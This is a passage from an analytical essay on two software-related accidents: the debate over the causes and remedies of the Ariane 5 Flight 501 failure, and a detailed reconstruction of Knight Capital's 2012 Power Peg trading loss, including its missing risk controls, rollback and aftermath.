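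He proposes "proof-based" system engineering, in which engineers first turn the customer's requirements and all assumptions about the environment into a complete statement of the problem. They then prove that their design solves it before choosing sizes and speeds, using figures from the customer. For Ariane 5, they would have had to ask for the range of horizontal velocity and of BH on the new rocket. This is an advantage over a precondition, because the method requires someone to provide the missing information.

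Le Lann is too optimistic about what proofs can replace. He claims that his method would in theory make integration testing unnecessary. But a proof covers only the assumptions that people write down, and the Ariane partners had agreed on a bad one. He also writes that the main computer used BH to steer the nozzles, which contradicts the board's finding that the alignment function had no purpose in flight. This mistake doesn't undermine his main argument, but a proof might include a similar misunderstanding as an assumption, which a test can expose. He accepts that the Ariane engineers can't be blamed for not using methods like his, because they were too new.

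Le Lann's later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, attributes the accident solely to a missing requirement that alignment stop at lift-off. Only an engineer who knew Ariane 5 could have specified it. The title refers to an imaginary rocket with Ariane 5's technology and Ariane 4's need for alignment after lift-off, which he believes the programme launched by mistake. *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a page from a Bielefeld University research group that studies the causes of accidents, calls his argument "compelling" and finds support for it in a graph of the accident's causes.

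Le Lann is right about who had the necessary knowledge, but a single cause is hard to accept. His own earlier report identifies ten separate faults. Either stopping alignment at lift-off or responding less drastically to exceptions would have saved this flight.

Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5: Who Dunnit?*, found that people tended to read the board's report through their own speciality. For example, programmers saw a programming error, designers a design error, and testers inadequate testing. A colleague pointed out to him that these people were all researchers, and that practitioners were less willing to accept the blame. Nuseibeh considers all these readings valid and adds his own, poor risk management. Leaving the variable BH unprotected was a compromise between robustness and processor load, and nobody reconsidered it when the rocket changed. This suggests that a good time for the check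 is when a programme decides to reuse a component.

### Which remedies would have worked?

Much of this dispute is about what to call the cause. It is more useful to ask whether each remedy would have saved the rocket if the partners had still left the trajectory out of the SRI's specification. The table covers five of the board's fourteen recommendations (R1 to R14) and the two proposals from outside the board.

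| Remedy | Link it would break | Would it have worked without the trajectory in the specification? |
|---|---|---|
| R1: stop alignment at lift-off and run nothing in flight that the flight does not need | Alignment running in flight | Yes |
| R2: run complete closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as possible | The fault going unnoticed until launch | Very probably, because the facility simulated the trajectory itself |
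| R3: never let a sensor stop sending its best data | The shutdown of both SRIs | Yes |
| R5: review all flight software for hidden assumptions and check the range of every variable | The unexamined limit on BH | Only if a reviewer asked for the trajectory |
| R10: put trajectory data in specifications and test requirements | The missing trajectory | Not applicable, since this supplies it |
| Preconditions (Jézéquel and Meyer) | The hidden limit on BH | Probably not |
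| Proof-based system engineering (Le Lann) | The missing requirements | It would have demanded the trajectory |

R1 and R3 would have worked even if nobody had discovered the overflow. To apply R1, an engineer needed to know only that Ariane 5 did not need alignment after lift-off, which was already known.

R3 would have covered other software errors too. A related recommendation, R6, is to confine an exception to the task in which it occurs, so that alignment could have failed while the attitude calculation continued. However, R3 gives up the shutdown rule's protection against damaged hardware. If two SRIs disagree and neither reports a fault, the main computer cannot tell which one's data to use. Le Lann gives the general rule that outvoting *f* units that may send any kind of wrong value takes more than 2*f* units in total, so tolerating one bad unit takes at least three. He acknowledges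 that a third SRI would not have saved Flight 501, because all three would have had the same fault. On the evidence of this flight, R3 was still a good trade-off, even with only two units.

R5 is the closest to what Jézéquel and Meyer wanted, and it has the same weakness. Without the trajectory, reviewers could have discovered that BH was unprotected, but not that it would overflow. R10 fills this gap with very little effort. It would not have guaranteed a test, but Lions considered the missing trajectory the main reason nobody ran one.

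R2 is the most expensive of the five and probably the most valuable, because it does not require anyone to identify the right assumption in advance. It would also have worked without any change to the SRI's code or specification, as even Garlington, who is sceptical of most easy answers, emphasises.

### Repairs and the return to flight

ESA turned the recommendations into a plan of more than 40 actions and required all of them to be completed before the second launch, Flight 502. By mid-December 1996, according to de Dalmau and Gigou, engineers had written and unit-tested the changes to the SRI's software. The SRI would no longer run alignment in flight, or any other function that the flight did not use. An exception would no longer shut the processor down. If the processor stopped anyway, the SRI would keep outputting its last valid values, which are nearly right for a short time, instead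 of the diagnostic pattern that had sent the nozzles to their limits.

The programme also reversed the 1992 decision. It equipped the simulation facility to connect to a real SRI processor and a gyro platform on a turntable, and it planned to run actual trajectories on the SRI's electronics.

Engineers also changed the main computers so that the standby computer's processor would no longer switch off after an anomaly, which removed a rule much like the one that had disabled the SRIs. They also moved the cutoff for automatically halting a launch from 3 seconds before main-engine ignition to 7 seconds after it, just before the boosters lit.

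The organisational changes were meant to keep embedded software from being overlooked again. The Industrial Architect became "Software Architect" for the whole rocket and had to approve the specification of each unit's software, take part in the reviews and work out how the software affected the rest of the system. The plan also called for a complete list of the information that could travel between the equipment and the main computer, which would have to include any diagnostic messages.

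The programme also re-examined the rest of its software. De Dalmau and Gigou report that a system-level analysis found no fundamental problem but led to several improvements. Le Lann asked whether the experts had found any errors that would have destroyed the next rocket. Most of the answers were uninformative ("it's secret", for example), but some experts told him they had found only non-fatal errors. This is second-hand, but it fits ESA's account. He adds that Ariane 4 had flown very successfully for over ten years with those errors on board.

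ESA first aimed to launch Flight 502 on 8 July 1997, but the target later moved to mid-September. FlightGlobal quoted an unnamed executive who thought a second failure could be a catastrophe for the whole European space industry. The rocket took off on 30 October. FlightGlobal's *Success of Ariane 5 buoys Europe despite low orbit* reported that the first-stage engine shut down slightly early and the rocket did not get as high as planned.

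ESA (1998) concluded from the flight data that the launcher had performed well overall. The most significant anomaly was an excessive twisting force that tended to roll the rocket around its long axis. ESA had narrowed the possible causes to a rough surface inside the main engine's nozzle and a broken rod in its mounting, neither of which involved software.

Le Lann counts Flights 502 and 503 as successes and notes that both flew with alignment switched off after lift-off. They therefore provided no evidence about whether anyone had corrected the alignment code. They also provided no evidence about the new response to exceptions, which a flight tests only if an exception occurs, so engineers had to get that evidence on the ground.

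Ariane 5's later problems were mostly mechanical. In 2001 its upper stage failed to deliver two satellites to the planned orbit, and SpaceDaily reported that the recovery plan included modifications to the stage's engine. Apart from the first flight, the rocket's only outright loss came in December 2002, when the nozzle of an upgraded main engine failed. Ariane 5 had flown 117 times by the time it retired in July 2023. Two losses give a success rate of 98.3%, close to the 98% design prediction that FlightGlobal reported in 1997. The rate falls to 95.7% if the three flights that released their satellites into the wrong orbits also count as failures: Flight 502, the 2001 flight, and a 2018 flight that set off in the wrong direction because its inertial units had received a wrong value.

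## How did a reused flag restart trading code that Knight had abandoned?

Unlike the Ariane alignment routine, which ran on schedule and in its original form, Power Peg started by accident nine years after Knight had abandoned it, and it no longer worked as its programmers had intended.

### How SMARS filled an order

SMARS, Knight's order router, split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders for exchanges and other trading venues. The child orders depended on liquidity, meaning how many shares others were ready to trade. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and one exchange had only 300 on offer, SMARS could send orders for the other 700 elsewhere. According to the SEC, SMARS alone accounted for about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares.

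Software that splits a parent order into child orders has to track how many shares have been executed, because an exchange receives only the child order and cannot tell whether the customer already has enough shares. In Power Peg, a "cumulative quantity function" added up the shares as child orders executed and signaled Power Peg to stop when the total reached the size of the parent order.

The SEC does not describe what kind of trading Power Peg did. Popular accounts often call it a test program that bought high and sold low on purpose. The idea may come from Nanex, a market data company, which believed that Knight had accidentally released software for testing its own trading systems. International Business Times reported part of Nanex's evidence, a stream of trades in the energy company Exelon in which each pair of trades lost about 15 cents, 40 times a second.

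The SEC's findings give little support to the theory that the abandoned code was a test program. A function that counts a parent order's shares and stops at the total looks built to fill customers' orders, and the SEC never mentions testing. The losses can also be explained without a test program, because anyone who repeatedly buys at the price sellers ask and sells at the lower price buyers offer loses the difference each time.

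### How Knight broke Power Peg

Power Peg, the code that Knight left on its live servers in 2003, presumably still worked at the time. If an order had started it by accident in 2004, the code would have filled the order and stopped.

In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS's sequence of steps so that it could use the function in another application. The SEC found that this "inadvertently disabled" the count in Power Peg, but did not explain exactly how. Perhaps the count now ran before an order reached Power Peg, so Power Peg never checked a total that included the shares it traded. On 1 August 2012, another part of Knight's order handling system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

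A simple test after the move would have been to give Power Peg a parent order for 1,000 shares on a test system and see whether it stopped at 1,000. This is far easier than putting an SRI on a turntable and feeding it a simulated flight. But somebody had to think of testing a function that had been unused for two years, and Knight had no written protocol that required it.

By 2012, Power Peg was therefore no longer correct code. Knight had altered it after retiring it, so the version on the eighth server had probably never filled a real order. People often describe the accident as old code coming back to life, but this suggests that the code had once worked in that form. Ariane 5, by contrast, ran unchanged code under new flight conditions, and this difference also matters for the comparison with trained models.

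### The new code and the old flag

Knight returned to this part of SMARS in 2012 because the New York Stock Exchange was introducing the Retail Liquidity Program (RLP), a scheme to attract more orders from individual, or retail, investors. The regulator's approval, published in the Federal Register as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE Amex LLC* (2012), allowed trading firms called Retail Liquidity Providers to offer these investors a better price than the exchange's best quote, using orders that the exchange did not display.

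The SEC approved the programme as a 12-month pilot on 3 July, 29 days before the exchange planned to start it on 1 August. Knight had to change its order handling before its customers could take part, though it may well have begun that work before the approval, based on the exchange's proposal.

The SEC does not say why Knight reused Power Peg's flag for the new function. A common reason to reuse a flag is that adding a new one may require changing the format of messages between systems, and every system that reads them. Power Peg's flag may also have seemed available because nobody had used it for nine years.

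Reusing the flag would have been safe if Knight had deleted Power Peg from every server before the first flagged order arrived. Starting on 27 July, three trading days before the launch, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed because no second technician checked the work and no written procedure required a check. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for developing and deploying code, but the SMARS group did not.

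Installing code in stages normally lets engineers find faults on the first server before they put the code on the rest. But the programme had not started, so probably no live orders carried the flag during those few days. A server with Power Peg would then have appeared to work as well as one with the RLP code.

Testing the new function on a correctly updated server would not have revealed the problem, because Power Peg was gone from that server and the flag started the RLP code, as Knight intended. To find the fault, Knight would have had to compare the code installed on all eight servers or send a flagged order to each one.

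When other brokers sent Knight orders for the new programme on 1 August, only the eighth server malfunctioned. Its copy of Power Peg began sending child orders and had no working count to stop it.

### One order, with and without the counter

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, and Power Peg sends child orders for 100 shares each, one after another, all of which fill completely. Suppose also that Power Peg reads the missing count of filled shares as zero, so it keeps sending orders. These numbers are invented, and the zero is an assumption, but any count that never reaches 1,000 would have the same effect.

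| Child orders filled | Shares bought | Counter working | Counter missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Count is 100: send another | Count is 0: send another |
| 2 | 200 | Count is 200: send another | Count is 0: send another |
| 9 | 900 | Count is 900: send another | Count is 0: send another |
| 10 | 1,000 | Count is 1,000: stop | Count is 0: send another |
| 11 | 1,100 | No further orders | Count is 0: send another |
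| 100 | 10,000 | No further orders | Count is 0: send another |

The two versions behave identically until the tenth child order is filled. The working version then stops, but the broken one calculates that it still has 1,000 - 0 = 1,000 shares to buy, and it gets the same result after every later trade. The customer wanted only 1,000 shares, so by the hundredth child order, Knight itself has bought 9,000 shares it never meant to own.

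At least one outsider guessed this mechanism. George Michaels, who ran a financial technology firm and had worked at Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, suggested in WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* that the algorithm had failed to register its completed trades. He compared it to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps pouring out buckets of water until the place floods.

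### What Power Peg did on 1 August

According to the SEC, the defective code processed 212 parent orders, all small retail orders. In about 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of child orders for them. These resulted in more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares.

A few divisions make these figures easier to grasp:

- 4,000,000 / 212 ≈ 18,900 executions per parent order
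- 397,000,000 / 4,000,000 ≈ 99 shares per execution
- 397,000,000 / 212 ≈ 1.9 million shares per parent order
- 4,000,000 / 2,700 seconds ≈ 1,500 executions per second

The average of 99 shares is close to 100, the usual trading unit for US shares, so many of the child orders may have been for 100 shares, as in the example, although the SEC does not give their sizes. If each parent order was active for the full 45 minutes, it produced about seven executions per second. At that rate, the ten child orders in the example would have taken less than two seconds, and all later executions would have been excess.

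Individual orders varied around these averages. The SEC does not say how many of the 212 orders reached the eighth server, and Knight later removed the new code from the other seven servers, which caused more orders to start Power Peg. Some orders may therefore have run for much less than 45 minutes.

The number of child orders is also uncertain. A press release from the SEC (2013) refers to more than 4 million orders, but the formal findings, which are the better source, give that figure as the number of executions and give only "millions" as the number of child orders. The two counts can differ because one order may fill in several trades or not at all.

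Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*, written soon after the accident, gave a different account, citing two unnamed people who said the old software had multiplied trades by one thousand. That would match the total if the average parent order was for about 1,900 shares, which is possible. But such a program would stop after trading a thousand times the order, while the one the SEC describes had no upper limit. The sources may have meant only that the trades were about a thousand times too large.

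In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price changes of more than 5%. In 37 of these, Knight accounted for over half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74.

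### Which conditions were necessary?

The accident required four things: Power Peg was still installed, its counter no longer worked, the new function reused Power Peg's flag, and Knight missed a server. The table shows the outcome of removing each one while keeping the other three in place as far as possible. Some of these outcomes are inferences, because the SEC does not describe how the old version of SMARS handled a flag it could not interpret.

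| What Knight could have done | Probable result for an RLP order on the eighth server |
|---|---|
| Deleted Power Peg before 2012 | The flag starts nothing, and SMARS either handles the order in the ordinary way or rejects it |
| Kept Power Peg's counter working | Power Peg starts, fills the order and stops |
| Given the new function its own flag | Power Peg stays dormant, and SMARS handles or rejects the order |
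| Updated all eight servers | The new function handles the order as intended |

Removing any one of the four conditions would have prevented the runaway orders, but only removing the last would have made the server work properly. If Knight had removed only one of the first three, some customers would have missed the new programme and Knight would have had an ordinary fault to fix.

The conditions were partly linked. Knight had combined removing the old code and installing the new code into one step, so a single omission left the eighth server with Power Peg and without its replacement. If Knight had first deleted Power Peg from every server, checked the result, and only then installed the RLP code, missing a server during installation would have been nearly harmless.

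Reusing the flag also made the installation much less tolerant of mistakes, because old and updated servers would interpret the same order differently until every server had changed. A staged installation made such a period inevitable, since the servers were updated at different times. If the flag had been new, a server that missed the update would only have been out of date.

Missing one server out of eight is also an easy mistake to make. If a technician had an assumed 1% chance of missing each server, independently of the others, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 - 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%. A second person who caught nine out of ten such mistakes would reduce this to about 0.8%. Checking the servers was therefore worth the small effort, but preventing one missed server from doing so much damage would have been even better.

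### Which mistake mattered most?

Since all four conditions were necessary for the accident, it is more useful to ask which one Knight could most reasonably have avoided than which one caused it. Opinions differ on the answer. In its press release, the SEC names two "critical technology missteps": the move of the code in 2005 and the faulty installation in 2012.

jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a blog post from October 2013, ranks the missing retest in 2005 as the biggest failure and the missing second check in 2012 as "perhaps least egregious". The 2003 decision comes first in time. The blogger would have preferred Knight to disable the unused code in the source, so that it could not run, and thinks firms should test any code they leave in a system, even if nobody uses it.

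The ranking is reasonable because the lost counter turned a small fault into a disaster. But a rule to keep testing unused code is expensive and easy to neglect, since the tests protect a function that brings in no business. Deleting the code costs less over nine years and removes the need for the tests. On this view, Knight's worse mistake was failing to revisit its 2003 decision to leave the code in place, though keeping it for a few months in case somebody needed it again would have been sensible.

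Surprisingly, the SEC describes the reuse of the flag but does not list it among Knight's failings, and the blogger's three failures do not include it either. Yet it was the only one of the four conditions that somebody deliberately introduced in 2012, presumably knowing that the flag had once started Power Peg. It was also the one that a different design choice could have avoided without extra testing or checking, although a new flag might have required changes to other systems.

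The SEC had a legal reason for its emphasis. It charged Knight under a market access rule that it had adopted only in November 2010, and as jrvarma.in points out, the mistakes of 2003 and 2005 came before that rule. The SEC therefore had to show that Knight's controls were inadequate in 2011 and 2012, not explain how the accident came about.

Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) takes this criticism much further. The author, an engineer who works on large websites, goes through the SEC's order paragraph by paragraph and argues that nobody should treat it as an explanation of the accident, because statements about what Knight should have done describe events that did not happen. They don't explain why the people involved thought their actions were sensible, which an organisation needs to know to prevent the next accident.

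This objection is fair if someone reads the table above as a list of careless decisions. The table shows what the accident depended on, but not how likely a competent engineer was to notice any of it beforehand. Kitchen Soap doubts that many engineers could name every active and inactive path through their own software.

The post also warns against judging a decision by its result, and asks whether readers would think Knight more prudent if it had lost only $1,000. If Power Peg's counter had been intact, the technician could have missed the same server and the mistake might have cost about that much. The size of the loss is therefore weak evidence of how careless the technician was.

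However, the post goes too far when it says that the SEC's order does not address explanation in any meaningful way. The order explains the runaway trading through a chain of technical events that readers can follow without knowing the engineers' motives. The post also says that the SEC never explains why Knight moved the counter, but a later paragraph of the order gives at least part of the reason, that Knight wanted the counter for another application.

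The SEC's order does not say whether the people doing this work knew that Power Peg still depended on the counter, whether anyone proposed a new flag in 2012, or how the technician kept track of the servers. Kitchen Soap notes that electronic trading had no independent body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the US. The SEC was both the main investigator and the prosecutor in the Knight case, while the Ariane board could examine a failure without having to prove that anyone had broken a rule.

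## Why could Knight not stop the orders for 45 minutes?

Staff at Knight noticed a problem almost as soon as the market opened. But no automatic control stopped the orders, and staff could not quickly find their source. One attempted repair then caused Power Peg to run on seven more servers.

### The emails before the market opened

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the official opening at 9:30. Some customers had sent orders for the new programme that were to trade earlier in the morning, separately from the 212 orders that later caused the damage. At about 8:01, as SMARS processed these early orders, one of Knight's internal systems began sending automated emails. The SEC found that 97 of them went to a group of staff before 9:30. The emails referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled".

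The emails named the router and the function involved in the problem, and Knight had almost an hour and a half before the market opened to copy the new code to one server. Nobody acted on the emails in that time or used them after the opening to diagnose the problem. Knight had not designed such messages, called "BNET rejects", as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The wording "Power Peg disabled" can't have helped, because Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier and the phrase could pass for a description of the normal state. It was strange that an order had called for Power Peg at all. The SEC does not explain why the function apparently rejected the early orders but ran after the opening.

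The SEC thinks a procedure for monitoring these messages could have prevented the accident. That depends partly on how many of them Knight's systems sent on an ordinary morning, which the SEC does not say. If 97 was normal, a conscientious employee might have skimmed them and taken no action. John Allspaw, the engineer who wrote the Kitchen Soap post, asks whether the system had sent such messages before and whether they contained enough information to act on. He also asks whether the number would seem as damning if it had been one, or 10,000.

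### Controls on the orders

Knight checked orders for errors before they reached SMARS, using controls in the customer interface, the order management system and the system for filling orders inside the firm. These controls could not have helped on 1 August, because the 212 customer orders contained no errors. The error arose inside SMARS, which sent orders to the market with no further checks in between.

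One control the SEC says Knight lacked would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. For the customer in the earlier example who wants 1,000 shares, a separate program checking orders as they left SMARS would have added up the child orders and blocked any that took the total above 1,000. If that program kept its own count, it would have worked despite Power Peg's broken counter.

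This is harder than it sounds. Exchanges do not fill every child order, so a router often has to cancel some and send replacements, and it may legitimately send orders for a total of more than 1,000 shares. JC, a commenter on the Kitchen Soap post, adds that replies from exchanges arrive after varying delays and that connections drop. But a crude control would have been enough here, such as one that stopped SMARS once the shares traded reached ten times the size of the parent order. At the average rate of about seven executions per second for each parent order, and 100 shares per execution, it would have stopped the example order after about 14 seconds.

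SMARS did have a price limit, which kept a parent order, and so its child orders, within 9.5% of the best price in the market when the order arrived. The limit protected against paying $30 for a $20 share, but not against buying too many shares at about $20. It also did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened and meant to send to the opening auction, and the SEC says the 212 orders were of this kind.

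### The account with a $2 million limit

Knight's systems correctly recorded that no customer had asked for the unwanted trades. When an execution came back from the market and did not match any unfilled part of a customer's order, the firm put the resulting position in a holding account called the 33 Account. Power Peg's surplus shares went into this account while SMARS kept buying and selling more.

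The 33 Account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, the combined value of the shares it owned and the shares it owed. Knight ended with a gross position of about $6.65 billion ($3.5 billion owned plus $3.15 billion owed), more than 3,300 times the limit. If the position had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Even at a hundredth of that rate, it would have taken less than a minute and a half.

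Exceeding the $2 million limit did not stop the orders, because Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could. The SEC treats this as a breach of its market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit. Knight had no firm-wide capital limit tied to automatic controls. It knew how to build one on a smaller scale, since certain strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

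To monitor the firm as a whole, Knight relied on PMON, a tool that displayed positions after trades had taken place. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account at the opening. But PMON did not send alerts or show limits, so anyone watching it had to know that the account's limit was $2 million. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

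The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was producing these positions. The people watching PMON therefore knew early that Knight had a serious problem, but they did not know that they needed to switch off SMARS.

### Why nobody disconnected SMARS

The New York Stock Exchange noticed the trading too. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* reports that the exchange's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said it had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. Some Knight employees also sent alarmed messages to their managers. By the third minute, trading volume on the exchange was 116% above the previous week's average, and at 9:58 it peaked at about six times the average.

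The delay baffled other traders. Howard Tai, an expert in high-speed trading, said that every firm he had worked for had an automatic kill switch that could immediately stop all trading. David Lauer, who had traded at a high-speed firm, would have been surprised if stopping the orders had taken even a minute or two.

One common explanation, argued in INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group*, is that the systems worked so fast that people had little time to stop them. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) uses Knight as its opening example of the risks of automated markets and applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". The theory predicts that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways that people cannot easily see or understand and are also tightly coupled, so that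 one part's output feeds straight into the next and leaves little time to intervene.

The first feature fits Knight well, since the staff had to trace a fault through a router, a reused flag and a function that most of them had probably never heard of. Tight coupling explains why Knight was in trouble within seconds, but 45 minutes is plenty of time to disconnect a router. Perrow's pessimism also seems misplaced here, because an automatic limit would have stopped Power Peg without anyone having to understand the fault. He warns that safety devices can add complexity and cause accidents of their own, but connecting the $2 million limit to order entry seems unlikely to have caused as much harm as Power Peg did.

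According to the SEC, Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident and relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the fault while trading continued. The SEC thought the team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

SMARS handled about 1% of US share trading, so disconnecting it would have stopped many legitimate customer orders. Allspaw (2019) compares Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted trading for about three hours in July 2015 when it found a software fault. Critics had attacked Knight for not halting, but the New York Times ran an opinion piece that, by Allspaw's summary, called the exchange's halt unnecessary. He and three colleagues had submitted an article praising the exchange, which the newspaper did not publish.

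Allspaw is warning against judging such decisions from the outside, and he is right that a halt can look foolish when no disaster follows. But his point also supports the SEC. If people expect criticism for stopping too early, a firm should decide beforehand how large an unexplained position can get before a person, or preferably a program, stops the trading.

### How the rollback made things worse

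At some point during the 45 minutes, Knight's engineers tried to repair the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that had received it correctly. Returning to the previous version is called a rollback, and it is one of the most common responses to a failure that follows a software update. The new code seemed the obvious cause because SMARS had run the old version for years and the trouble had started on the new code's first day of use.

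But the old version had been safe only because no orders carried Power Peg's flag. Since that morning, customers' orders for the new programme had been arriving with the flag set to "yes", and they continued to do so after the rollback restored the old code.

| Code on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, with Power Peg | Normal trading, as before 1 August | Power Peg runs and does not stop |
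| New version, with the RLP function | Normal trading | The RLP function runs as intended |

Seven of the eight servers handled flagged orders correctly until the rollback, which made them run Power Peg as the eighth already did. If the orders were spread evenly, about one in eight had been going wrong before the rollback, and all of them did afterwards. Returning to the old version would have been safe only if Knight had also stopped sending flagged orders to SMARS, for example by withdrawing from the new programme for the day.

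The rollback may also have made the fault harder to find, because it left all eight servers with the same code and the same fault. Before the rollback, only one server was faulty, and comparing it with the other seven would have pointed to the missed installation.

The SEC does not say when the rollback took place or how the trading finally stopped. The peak in trading volume at 9:58 is not good evidence of when the rollback happened, because the volume included other traders reacting to Knight's orders. The SEC says that the rollback caused additional incoming orders to start Power Peg, but also that Knight received the 212 orders before the opening. Both can be true if some of those orders reached SMARS well after they reached Knight.

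### The test data of October 2011

Knight had made a similar but smaller mistake ten months earlier. One weekend in October 2011, it used test data in a disaster recovery exercise. Its lead market-making desk, which continuously offered to buy and sell certain shares, was still using the test data when trading began on Monday. The desk's system generated real offers from that data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

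Knight responded by restricting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting prices after any trade, and adding a check of the test data to the checklist for such exercises. These changes were sensible, and the second was an automatic stop of the kind SMARS lacked, but they applied to only one system and one exercise. The SEC criticises Knight for not asking whether it could prevent erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause, and says its fixes were designed only to stop "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

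The SEC expected Knight to consider a general question about erroneous orders, not to foresee Power Peg's return. The market access rule already required Knight to consider that question, and had applied since July 2011, three months before the October incident. In the Kitchen Soap post, Allspaw calls finding missed warnings in the past a textbook example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened. His objection does not answer the SEC's criticism, because considering the general question did not require Knight to predict this particular failure.

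Knight had reviewed its controls for the new rule and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required evaluating controls or only noting that they existed. The Ariane board was similarly concerned about reviewers who check that an analysis was done without judging the analysis itself.

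The chief executive's annual certificate had the same weakness. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepts that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance.

### How far Allspaw's criticism holds

Allspaw objects that statements about what Knight should have done cannot explain why its staff acted as they did. He adds that an investigator can learn why only with the help of the people who did the work.

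Allspaw is most convincing on the rollback. In the Kitchen Soap post, he asks whether anyone would be surprised that engineers facing a fault in new software went back to the last working version. He also asks what signals made the rollback look promising, whether the symptoms resembled anything the team had seen before, and whether the team discussed the rollback or one person acted alone. The SEC answers none of these questions. It reports that the rollback made the problem worse and blames the lack of guidance, but, contrary to what Allspaw suggests, it does not call the rollback unreasonable.

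More context of this sort would be valuable. For example, the New York Stock Exchange issued three other changes to its trading rules on 1 August alone, besides launching the new programme (Gandel, 2012, *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*). Staff who had to keep up with such changes may have had little time for a second check. Allspaw's approach is better than that of Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, who blamed "knuckleheads" (IEEE Spectrum, *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*).

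Allspaw's argument is much weaker on the firm's risk controls. He writes that an outsider can judge whether a control is "appropriate" only by its outcome, so Knight's controls must have counted as appropriate the day before the accident. But anyone could have found on 31 July that PMON could not stop an order and that nothing enforced the $2 million limit Knight itself had set. JC makes much the same point in the comments on the post, noting that the SEC had prescribed such controls well in advance. JC thinks it must be frustrating for the regulator still to find order routers without them. Allspaw replies that the rule is far from exact, and that ten firms would give ten different answers about what is appropriate. Those firms might well disagree about the right limit, but it is hard to imagine any of them allowing $6.65 billion in an account meant to hold $2 million.

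Allspaw goes through most of the SEC's order in detail but leaves out the paragraphs on capital limits because he sees little value in them for explanation or prevention. Those paragraphs describe the 33 Account and PMON, and they do more than any others to explain why the trading lasted so long. He also skips most of the findings on Knight's compliance reviews, which partly explain the firm's confidence in its controls, even though he lists that confidence among the things an investigator should look into.

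Allspaw's objection is sound for statements about people but mostly fails for statements about machinery, and the dispute is easier to settle if the two are kept apart. We learn little from "The technician should have noticed the eighth server" unless we know what he could see. But "A limit connected to order entry would have stopped the trading" is true whatever anyone was thinking, and an engineer can use it to build a safer system.

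Richard Cook, a safety researcher who has worked with Allspaw, comments under the post that people's judgements remain biased by the outcome even after someone warns them about the bias. He thinks a fully objective account of an accident is impossible. The SEC's order is a settlement over whether Knight broke a rule, so it is good evidence about which controls existed but poor evidence about why people made their choices.

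### How the positions became a loss

Most of Knight's loss probably came from selling the shares it had bought, after Power Peg had stopped. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, explains that Knight's purchases had pushed prices up, and that it then had to sell the overvalued shares for less. Newspapers soon divided the loss by the number of minutes the trading had lasted, which is misleading because Knight did not lose the money at a steady rate while Power Peg ran.

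Suppose, with invented numbers, that Power Peg buys a $10 share until the price reaches $11, paying $10.50 on average. When it stops, the price falls back to $10, and Knight loses 50 cents a share selling what it bought (its long position). In another stock, Power Peg sells shares that Knight does not own (a short position), which pushes the price from $10 down to $9, and it receives $9.50 on average. The price then returns to $10, and Knight loses 50 cents a share buying them back. This is why Knight's short positions did not offset the losses on its long ones.

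Knight's long and short positions protected it from movements in the market as a whole, because they differed by only about $350 million. A 1% fall in every share price would have cost it about $3.5 million. The actual loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion gross position.

Knight also had to sell the shares in a hurry. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount, which freed up Knight's capital but added to its loss.

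The two figures usually quoted for the loss come from different dates. On 2 August, Knight announced that it had traded out of the whole position at a pre-tax loss of "approximately $440 million", according to The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital (2012) raised this to $461.1 million, made up of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees. The SEC's "over $460 million" is probably the same total, although the SEC attributes all of it to the positions. The later figures are better because Knight had more time to prepare them.

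### Rescue, merger and penalty

Knight could not easily absorb the loss. InvestmentNews' *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers* quotes a report that Knight had $365 million in cash at the end of June. Knight's shares fell 32% on the day of the accident and another 63% the next day, to $2.58.

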